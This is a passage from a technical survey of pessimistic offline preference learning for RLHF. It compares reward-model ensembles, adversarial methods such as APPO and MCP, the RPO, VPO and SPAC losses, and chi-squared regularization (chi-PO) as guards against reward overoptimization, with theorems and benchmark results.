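*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses pessimistic offline learning by assuming an oracle that turns a reward function into a policy. With such an oracle, pessimistic MLE can be made oracle-efficient by solving a game between greedy policies and worst-case weights, which takes $(G/\varepsilon)^2$ oracle calls to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. For general reward classes, the oracle would also have to solve FREEHAND's inner minimum. Kang and Oh designed APPO to avoid constructing the confidence set.

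### Ensembles of reward models

One shortcut is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The developer then scores a response by the lowest of the models' rewards, or by their average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. According to *RewardUQ*, such ensembles are the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models.

Ten separate networks take ten times as much compute to train and run as one, but sharing most of the network removes nearly all of the extra compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) first trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. It then added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten output layers, which have 20,480 weights in total. One pass through the network returns ten rewards.

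The disagreement between such layers can be a poor measure of the uncertainty that remains given the data. With the network frozen, fitting each layer is a convex problem, so layers trained to convergence on the same data agree in every direction that the comparisons cover. In the earlier example of 70 wins in 100 comparisons, every layer would estimate a reward gap of 0.85 and the ensemble would show no uncertainty, although the likelihood set contained gaps from 0.33 to 1.40. In directions that no comparison covers, gradient training leaves each layer's weights at their random starting values, so the disagreement depends on how widely the developer spread those values.

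Training each member on a random resample of the comparisons fixes the first problem, because the estimates of that gap would then have a standard deviation of about 0.22, which matches the usual standard error. The second problem remains, since resampling cannot add comparisons in a direction that has none.

Ensembles also lack the property the guarantees depend on, because a handful of fitted networks almost certainly doesn't include the true reward. If ten networks made independent errors and each had a 50% chance of overestimating any given response, all ten would overestimate about one response in 1,024. Among a million candidates, roughly 1,000 would have a true reward below even their lowest score, and optimization favours these responses. Real ensemble members share training data and often a pre-trained model, so their errors are correlated and the number is probably higher.

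*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarizes mixed experimental results. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that conservative scoring can substantially reduce overoptimization, especially when labels are noisy. Ensembles whose members had different pre-training held up better under optimization than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but every member shared some failures, which remained. In 2022, Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on resampled data and found that the members' disagreement was only weakly related to their actual error, which they attributed partly to fine-tuning all the members from one language model. A penalty based on such disagreement will miss many of the errors that pessimism is meant to prevent.

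## Adversarial training in place of a confidence set

FREEHAND keeps every reward that fits the comparisons well enough and rules out the rest. Adversarial training replaces this limit with a price. The inner minimization, usually called the adversary, may choose any reward in the class $\mathcal G$, but a reward that fits the comparisons badly adds a penalty to the quantity being minimized. With $\hat r$ for the maximum likelihood estimate and $w>0$ for the price, the objective is

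$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\big[V_r(\pi)+w\,D(r)\big],\qquad D(r)=\mathcal L(\hat r)-\mathcal L(r).$$

This is the Lagrangian relaxation of FREEHAND's constrained problem, with $w$ in place of $\beta$ and a constant added. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers that relaxation as a practical substitute for the constrained problem. The method alternates gradient steps, and the policy step raises the log-probability of a sampled trajectory's actions in proportion to the trajectory's reward, though the printed formula omits the logarithm. The paper gives no rule for choosing $w$, and alternating gradient steps can fail to converge even in very simple games, such as the one with objective $xy$, where they circle the solution without approaching it.

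### How high the price must be

Suppose for now that the optimization succeeds. Whether the relaxation keeps FREEHAND's guarantee then depends on $w$. Take a finite class and FREEHAND's slack $\zeta=\log(2|\mathcal G|/\delta)$. The proof for the confidence set supplies two facts that hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The true reward has $D(r^\star)\le\zeta$, and every reward $r$ in the class has a mean squared error of at most $(D(r)+2\zeta)/n$ in its predicted preferences. A reward can therefore undervalue the target policy by at most $C_r\kappa\sqrt{(D(r)+2\zeta)/n}$, at a price of $wD(r)$. Comparing the objective at the target with its value at the learned policy then gives

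$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C_r^2\kappa^2}{4wn}+3w\zeta.$$

The bound is smallest when the weight is $w=C_r\kappa/\sqrt{12n\zeta}$. It then equals $C_r\kappa\sqrt{3\zeta/n}$, the same bound this proof gives for the confidence set. But this choice of $w$ depends on $C_r$, which developers don't know. If they set $w=1/\sqrt n$ instead, the bound still falls like $1/\sqrt n$, but it grows with $C_r^2$ rather than $C_r$.

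Other choices of $w$ lose the guarantee. With $w=1/n$, which puts a weight of 1 on the average log-loss, the first term stays at $C_r^2\kappa^2/4$ however many comparisons there are. Kang and Oh reject this choice for the same reason. Suppose response A is better than response B by 1, B is the reference, and labellers have compared the two so often that the gap is known exactly. The adversary still understates the gap, and the learned policy picks A with probability only $\sigma(1)-\tfrac12=0.23$. It loses 0.77 per prompt, and more data does not help. A weight of 5 on the average log-loss would fix this example, but if the gap were 0.1, the weight would have to be 40.

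The adversary can lower the policy's value with little loss of likelihood because the log-likelihood is flat near its maximum. A small cut in a reward lowers the policy's value in proportion to the cut, but lowers the log-likelihood only in proportion to the square of the cut.

A penalty coefficient that stays fixed as $n$ grows fails in the opposite way, because the term $3w\zeta$ remains. If that coefficient is large, the penalty keeps the adversary from lowering even a reward estimate that rests on a single label, so the learner is nearly greedy.

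### APPO

Kang and Oh presented adversarial preference-based policy optimization (APPO) at the ICLR conference in 2025. They replace the likelihood in the penalty with an absolute error. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data, the penalty is $\lambda$ times

$$\mathcal E(r)=\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big|\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big)\Big|.$$

This penalty has a kink at $\hat r$, so it grows in proportion to even a small departure from $\hat r$. The optimal policy's value relative to the data can be lower under a reward $r$ than under $\hat r$ by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}\mathcal E(r)$, where $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is per-trajectory concentrability. If $\lambda>C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, the penalty for the departure exceeds the drop in that policy's value, so one fixed $\lambda$ works at every sample size. No such bound holds for a policy that the data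 don't cover, and the adversary can lower its value with little penalty.

The penalty also needs no labels beyond those used to fit $\hat r$, so developers can compute it on unlabelled trajectories.

A simpler version, APPO-rollout, runs the current policy to see which trajectories it produces, so it needs the true transitions or a simulator. The main algorithm avoids this by letting the adversary choose a value function instead of a reward. For any reward, the gap between the values of a policy $\pi$ and the data policy $\mu$ satisfies

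$$V_r^\pi-V_r^\mu=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\mu}\big[Q_h^\pi(s_h,\pi(s_h))-Q_h^\pi(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $Q_h^\pi$ is the expected future reward of an action if $\pi$ makes all later choices. The right-hand side needs only recorded states and actions. A candidate $f$ for $Q^\pi$ also implies a reward, namely $f_h(s,a)$ minus the expected value of $f_{h+1}$ at the next state under $\pi$. The algorithm runs as follows.

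1. Fit $\hat r$ to the comparisons and a transition model to the trajectories, and start from the policy that picks actions uniformly.
2. Choose the $f$ that minimizes the sum above plus $\lambda$ times the discrepancy between its implied reward and $\hat r$.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta f_h(s,a))$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, and return one of the $T$ policies at random.

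The average over rounds has a guarantee, even if the policy keeps cycling from round to round, because the adversary gives a full response in each round and the policy moves in small steps.

Theorem 4.1 of Kang and Oh assumes additive rewards, classes that contain the true reward and transitions, and a value class $\mathcal F$ that contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy and every candidate reward. With $M$ labelled pairs, $N$ unlabelled pairs and returns of at most $R$, the suboptimality is of order

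$$C_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}}+RH\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta),\,\log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)\}}{N}}+RH\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}},$$

where $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal P$ are the classes for one step's reward and transitions. Halving the error takes 4 times as many comparisons and rounds, but 16 times as many unlabelled pairs, because $T$ also appears in the second term. FREEHAND would need only 4 times as many. This may be a good trade, since unlabelled trajectories are usually much cheaper than human judgements.

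The coverage requirement is strong. In the earlier left-right example, $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ was about a million for 20 steps, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed it. Kang and Oh cite FREEHAND's lower bound as proof that per-trajectory coverage is essential, but the example behind that bound uses a non-additive reward. APPO assumes additive rewards and data from one Markov policy, and Ren and Xie obtained guarantees from per-step coverage under these conditions. Kang and Oh note that their analysis also works with a ratio of reward errors in place of $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and this ratio can be far smaller.

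### MCP

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the value class. Their algorithm, model-based conservative planning (MCP), lets the adversary choose a reward $r$ and a transition model $P$ together:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r,P}\Big[J(\pi;r,P)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]+\lambda_1\mathcal E_1(r)+\lambda_2\mathcal E_2(P)\Big].$$

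$J(\pi;r,P)$ is the policy's expected reward in the model with reward $r$ and transitions $P$. $\mathcal E_1$ is APPO's absolute error, computed on the labelled pairs, and $\mathcal E_2$ measures how far $P$ is from the fitted transition model. In each round, the algorithm finds the worst $r$ and $P$ for the current policy, then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times the action's expected total reward in that model. It again outputs a policy chosen at random from all rounds.

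As printed, $\mathcal E_2$ compares only the probabilities of the next states that occurred. Suppose 1,000 next states are equally likely, and the adversary moves half of the probability to a state that never occurs. The probability of each of the 1,000 states falls by only 0.0005, so the penalty is tiny. The theorem measures transition errors in total variation distance, which is 0.5 here, and the penalty presumably should too.

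Theorem 4.1 of Wang and Zhou assumes that the classes contain the true reward and transitions, and bounds the loss relative to any target policy by a quantity of order

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}+\kappa R\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_R/\delta)}{N}}+RH\,(C_P+M_P)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$N$ is now the number of labelled pairs, $R$ bounds the trajectory reward, and $\mathcal N_R$ and $\mathcal N_P$ are bracketing numbers. $C_R$ and $C_P$ compare reward and transition errors, respectively, under the target policy with those in the data. $M_P$ makes the same comparison for the policies the algorithm produces during training, using the transition models the adversary picked against them.

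$M_P$ weakens the claim of partial coverage. The first of those policies chooses actions uniformly, so it may visit many states that the data don't contain. Unless the transition class generalizes well to those states, $M_P$ can be very large even if the data cover the target policy perfectly. The value of $\lambda_2$ in the theorem also depends on $M_P$, which is unknown before training and itself depends on $\lambda_2$.

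Wang and Zhou derive tighter bounds for transitions with known structure. For instance, if each state variable depends on only a few others, the complexity of the transition class no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Results on simulated robots

Both papers use Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Kang and Oh compare segments of 25 steps. They compute the labels from the true reward and record a tie if the segments' totals differ by 12.5 or less. Wang and Zhou describe the feedback as human, though they use the same benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent with 1,000 comparisons. MR fits a per-step reward and then runs implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method that is itself conservative about unfamiliar actions. The "true rewards" column shows implicit Q-learning with the true reward.

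| Task | True rewards | MR | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88 | 8 | 59 | 63 |
| Button press with wall | 56 | 0 | 63 | 70 |
| Box close | 93 | 27 | 34 | 11 |
| Dial turn | 75 | 69 | 81 | 48 |
| Sweep | 98 | 88 | 17 | 21 |
| Sweep into | 79 | 26 | 18 | 34 |
| Drawer open | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Lever pull | 98 | 89 | 77 | 83 |
| Mean | 86 | 51 | 56 | 54 |

APPO beats MR on five of these tasks, and on three of the eight with 500 comparisons. Its two large wins are on the button tasks, where MR almost never succeeds, and its large loss is on sweep. MCP has the best average rank but not the best mean performance, contrary to what Wang and Zhou report. It beats APPO in 11 of the 16 rows for 500 and 1,000 comparisons, mostly by small margins, but loses badly on dial turn. Over all 16 rows, APPO's average success rate is 55% and MCP's is 51%. MCP was run with three random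 seeds and APPO with five, and the standard deviations are often above 10 points, so it is still unclear which method is better.

It is also hard to tell how much of this performance comes from pessimism. MCP made little progress on lever pull when Wang and Zhou set $\lambda_1=0$, but any method would fail without that penalty because nothing else ties the reward to the comparisons. Raising the penalty is a more useful test, because a very high penalty holds the reward at $\hat r$ and makes the learner greedy with respect to it. Increasing $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 lowered success on drawer open from 99% to 86%, and on sweep into from 31% to 20%. This suggests that pessimism helps, though the results come from only three seeds.

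The implementation in these experiments also departs from the theory. Kang and Oh's practical version has no transition model and uses the recorded next state instead, which is exact only if transitions are deterministic. They give the adversary's term a weight of 0.03, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 33, ignoring other changes of scale. They chose this weight by performance rather than by estimating $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$.

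### Two claims to be first

Kang and Oh describe APPO as the first algorithm for offline preference learning over trajectories with both a statistical guarantee and a practical implementation. Wang and Zhou claim the same for MCP under partial coverage with unknown transitions. That qualification doesn't exclude APPO, whose main version estimates the transitions and whose theorem needs coverage of only the optimal policy. In their comparison table, Wang and Zhou acknowledge that APPO has a guarantee under partial coverage. They list "known transition dynamics/value function realizability" as its extra requirement, but only APPO-rollout needs known transitions. The real difference is that MCP replaces APPO's assumption about the value class with other requirements.

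| | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sum of per-step rewards | Any function of the trajectory |
| Classes that must contain the truth | Rewards, transitions, values of all policies | Rewards, transitions |
| Coverage | Optimal policy, per trajectory | Target policy, plus transition errors of every policy met in training |
| Solved in each round | One minimization over value functions | Joint minimization over rewards and transitions, then planning in the chosen model |
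| Labelled pairs for error $\varepsilon$ | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Unlabelled pairs for error $\varepsilon$ | Order $1/\varepsilon^4$ | None |

Wang and Zhou compare MCP's $1/\varepsilon^2$ with APPO's $1/\varepsilon^4$, but APPO's figure counts unlabelled trajectories. They also say that APPO's result is limited to finite classes, although Kang and Oh note that a standard covering argument extends it to infinite ones.

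Both papers use "tractable" to mean that the algorithm builds no confidence set and that gradient methods can be run on its objective. Neither paper proves a bound on running time. Kang and Oh acknowledge that choosing $f$ is generally a non-convex problem, and their theorem assumes that this problem has been solved. Their result is close to oracle efficiency, with the penalized fit as the oracle.

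MCP assumes more. Its reward can depend on the whole trajectory, so an action's expected reward depends on the history before it, which the state in the policy update must include. Even computing an expected reward can then be intractable. In the earlier example of a reward for satisfying a logical formula, the uniform policy's expected reward is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, and computing that share exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether any assignment satisfies it. For additive rewards this obstacle disappears, and the remaining difficulty is the joint minimization.

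### How the adversary becomes one extra loss term

When a policy gives a single response to a prompt, the adversary can disappear altogether. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show this for regularized preference optimization (RPO). They start from the Lagrangian objective with a KL penalty added:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big[\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-w\,\mathcal L(r)\Big].$$

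The expectations also average over prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline that plays the role of the reference distribution. The derivation has four steps.

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The objective is convex in $r$, because the log-likelihood of the comparisons is concave in the rewards, and it is strictly concave in $\pi$ because of the KL term. If the reward class is also convex and mild regularity conditions hold, the swap changes neither the optimal value nor the optimal policy.

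2. Solve the inner maximum over $\pi$, which is now the ordinary KL-regularized problem for a fixed reward. Its solution is $\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and its value is $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]$. What remains is a single minimization:
$$\min_r\Big[\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]-w\,\mathcal L(r)\Big].$$

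3. Write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as in DPO: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x)$. In the first two terms $\log Z_r$ cancels, leaving $-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big]$. It also cancels in $\mathcal L$, for the same reason as in DPO.

4. Minimize over policies instead of rewards, drop the constant that contains $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and divide by $w$:
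$$\min_\pi\Big[\underbrace{-\mathcal L\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)}_{\text{DPO loss}}\;-\;\frac\beta w\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{imitation of the baseline}}\Big].$$

The last term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses from the baseline. An adversary that lowers the policy's rewards relative to the baseline therefore has the same effect as training the policy to imitate the baseline. The extra computation is small, especially if the baseline consists of the dataset's preferred responses, which the DPO loss already evaluates.

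Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset has one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss is then $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)>0$, so a policy that gives $a$ half the time and the worst response, $c$, the other half has the same loss as one that always gives $a$. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss makes the policy that always gives $a$ the only minimizer.

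The baseline matters as much here as the reference vector did for linear rewards. If the baseline is the reference policy instead of the preferred response, the loss is smallest when $c$ keeps its reference probability of 0.1, whatever the weight of the extra term, because the comparison contains no information about $c$. With preferred responses as the baseline, the probability of $c$ goes to zero, which would be a mistake if $c$ were the best of the three.

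Liu and colleagues prove a suboptimality bound of order $C^2\sqrt{\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/N}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures how well the comparisons cover the target policy and $\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$ measures the complexity of the reward class. The square on $C$ is expected when the penalty weight is set without knowing the coverage. Raising $C$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the required number of comparisons by 10,000, compared with 100 for FREEHAND.

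The guarantee depends on the swap, which requires a convex reward class. The functions that a network of fixed size can represent usually don't form a convex set, because representing the average of two networks generally takes a larger one. For language models, the derivation therefore gives a good reason to add the extra term but doesn't fully prove that it works.

### VPO and SPAC

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO) arrives at the same loss by a different route. Its offline version chooses the reward that minimizes

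$$-\mathcal L(r)+\alpha\max_\pi\big[\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

so among rewards that fit equally well, it prefers the one that promises the least to its own best policy. Adding a constant to all rewards would change that promise without changing the fit, so the paper requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. Substituting the closed form for the best policy gives RPO's loss with $\alpha=1/w$ and the calibration policy as the baseline. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ gives an optimistic algorithm for learners who can collect new comparisons.

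For linear rewards, the paper sets $\alpha=\sqrt N$. With $N$ comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, this gives the imitation term a weight of $0.1/\sqrt N$ relative to the average DPO loss, or 0.001 for 10,000 comparisons. The relative weight on imitation should therefore shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

The theorem for this choice gives a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, but one of its constants grows with $\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2$, where $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ measures how well the data cover the *learned* policy. If that policy differs from the calibration policy by one unit in a direction that no comparison covers, $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ is $\sqrt N$ and the bound grows with more data. Pessimism normally removes the need to cover the learned policy, and the requirement here probably comes from the proof, not the algorithm. The bound derived above for general $w$ depends only on the target's coverage.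 It also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty is the same under every reward and cancels.

SPAC (self-play with an adversarial critic), which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the alternating rounds. In each round, a critic fits the comparisons while rating the current policy's responses low relative to the data. The policy then shifts towards responses that the critic rates highly. If this shift multiplies each probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times the critic's score, the score equals $\frac1\eta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The critic therefore needs no separate network, and the policy trains against its previous version. Ji and colleagues proved a guarantee under single-policy concentrability for general function classes and tested SPAC on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

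### Results on language models

Liu and colleagues applied RPO to the training set-ups of two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, whose developers had used DPO. DPO substantially lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data, and RPO largely prevented this. RPO also outperformed DPO on two standard chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Other developers had already added similar imitation terms to preference training for practical reasons, and the theory partly explains this practice.

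The offline test of VPO used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired each correct answer with three wrong ones. On two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-xl, DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. The comparison included DPO and a variant called IPO, but no model trained only to imitate the correct answers, so it doesn't separate the benefit of pessimism from that of supervised training on those answers.

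These tests date from 2024, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. The later experiments by Kang and Oh and by Wang and Zhou support adversarial training on simulated robots, where the policy, data and horizon are very different from those of language models. They do not show how much the extra loss term helps larger and newer language models.

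## Staying close to a reference policy instead of computing a bound

Most developers already use a KL penalty to discourage a policy from diverging from the reference policy, and this penalty takes almost no computation. If it also kept the policy away from responses with uncertain rewards, they could do without confidence sets, adversaries and ensembles. Whether it does depends on the size of $\beta$ and on whether the policy is judged by its true reward or by the KL-regularized objective.

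### How far a KL penalty lets the policy move

For one prompt and a reward $r$, the closed form given earlier for the optimal KL-regularized policy is

$$\pi_r(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Solving this for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and substituting it into the KL-regularized objective gives, for every policy $\pi$,

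$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_r$. Any other policy therefore falls short of the optimum by $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_r)$.

Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest reward. Since $Z$ is an average of the values $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, it lies between the smallest and the largest of them, and therefore

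$$e^{-R/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\le\;e^{R/\beta}.$$

With $R/\beta=1$, the policy can make a response at most 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference. With $R/\beta=10$, the limit is about 22,000 times, so a response that the reference gives once in a million times has a probability of at most 2.2%. With $R/\beta=20$, the limit is 485 million times, and the policy can give that same response almost every time.

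As responses become rarer under the reference policy, the KL penalty grows too slowly to match the uncertainty in their rewards. Moving all the probability to a response with reference probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$. If the $n$ compared pairs were drawn from the reference policy, that response appears about $2np$ times in the data, so the error in its estimated reward is of order $1/\sqrt{np}$. When $p$ falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the error grows 100-fold but the penalty only triples.

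### A penalty that grows with the error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the KL divergence by the chi-squared divergence. Up to a constant factor and shift, this is the average probability ratio

$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$C^\pi$ equals 1 for the reference policy and $1/p$ for a policy that always gives the same response, where $p$ is that response's probability under the reference. For best-of-16 sampling without ties, $C^\pi\approx8.3$.

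Suppose both responses in every comparison came from the reference, and let $\varepsilon_n$ be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward gaps over such pairs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated value of a policy relative to the reference is at most

$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_n\;\le\;\beta C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{4\beta}.$$

Subtracting $\beta C^\pi$ from the estimated value therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, up to a small constant that is the same for every policy. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the KL divergence does not give such a bound, whatever the multiple.

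The three-way split from pessimistic MLE now applies. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the estimated reward minus $\beta C^\pi$, then for any target $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_n+\beta C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{4\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from excessive caution, and the third is the loss that overoptimization can still cause. With $\beta=\varepsilon_n/(2\sqrt{C^\pi})$ the total is $2\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_n$. This choice requires knowing how well the data cover the target. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon_n/2$ avoids that, but the bound then grows with $C^\pi$ instead of its square root.

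### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a loss that needs no separate reward model, as in DPO. The DPO derivation expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy, but a policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the expression then breaks down. Adding a KL penalty keeps every probability positive. With both penalties, the reward is $\beta\varphi(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where

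$$\varphi(z)=z+\log z.$$

DPO has $\log z$ in the same place. The resulting algorithm, $\chi$PO, maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta\varphi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}\Big)-\beta\varphi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\Big)\right]\right),$$

where the clip limits the difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$. The KL part only has to be present, and its weight relative to the chi-squared part can be any positive number up to 1 without affecting the guarantee.

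The extra $z$ lowers the limit on how far the policy can move from the reference. On every prompt some response has a ratio of at most 1, because the ratios average to 1 under the reference. For that response $\varphi$ is at most 1, and for any other response it is at most $R/\beta$ higher. Since $\varphi(z)\ge z$ for $z\ge1$, no ratio exceeds $1+R/\beta$. For $R/\beta=10$ the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

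Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues states that, with $\beta$ tuned to the target and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The policy class $\Pi$ must contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward under both penalties, and $V$ bounds the reward gaps that policies in $\Pi$ imply. The factor $e^{2R}$ plays the role of $\kappa$. Unlike the guarantee for RPO, the theorem does not require a convex class. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of RPO's type can fail without convexity.

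The guarantee uses the reference policy as a stand-in for what the data cover. When a preference dataset contains responses from other models, as many do, $C^\pi$ no longer measures coverage. The coefficient also ignores similarity between responses. With a confidence ellipsoid, a rare response can be identified as safe because its features resemble those of common ones, but the chi-squared penalty depends only on the response's probability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't seem to extend to the finer coverage measures used in some earlier work.

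### An example of overoptimization in DPO

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. There are two candidate rewards, and the first is the true one.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

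In about 13.5% of large datasets, neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in any of the $n$ comparisons. The two candidates then fit the data equally well, so maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. No method can be expected to find $a_1$, but the policy that always gives $a_0$ has $C^\pi=2$ and is a reasonable target.

With $n=10{,}000$ and the wrong reward, solving for the two policies gives these losses relative to always giving $a_0$:

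| $\beta$ | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

At $\beta=0.05$, DPO gives the worthless response $a_2$ a probability of 69%. The probability of $a_0$ falls from 50% to 31%, and that of $a_3$ falls almost to zero, so DPO has lowered the probability of every response in the dataset. Researchers have often observed this drop in practice. $\chi$PO instead raises the probability of $a_0$.

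For larger $\beta$ the order reverses, because $\chi$PO is then more cautious than DPO. In the example as printed, DPO loses only about $1/\sqrt n$ with $\beta=1/\log n$ (0.11 in the table), so Huang and colleagues go too far in writing that no $\beta$ gives DPO a good trade-off here. They refer to an appendix for a more elaborate construction that covers every $\beta$.

Such a construction can work by adding a second, equally common prompt with two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by $1/\log n$. If $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, DPO loses about 0.25 or more on the first prompt. If $\beta$ is larger, DPO gives the worse response to the second prompt at least 12% of the time, so its average loss across the two prompts is at least $0.06/\log n$, which falls far more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

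### Tests on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
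| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. $\chi$PO degrades much less with long training and a small $\beta$, though its performance also declined after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. Part of its lead at equal $\beta$ arises because the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO, whose policy stayed closer to the reference throughout. A fairer test would compare the two at equal distance from the reference, or tune each separately on a larger model.

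### Faster learning of the regularized objective

Other work judges a policy by the regularized objective itself. Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be the true expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, $\pi^\star_\beta$ the policy that maximizes it, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that is optimal for some estimate $\hat r$. A second-order Taylor expansion of $\log Z$ gives

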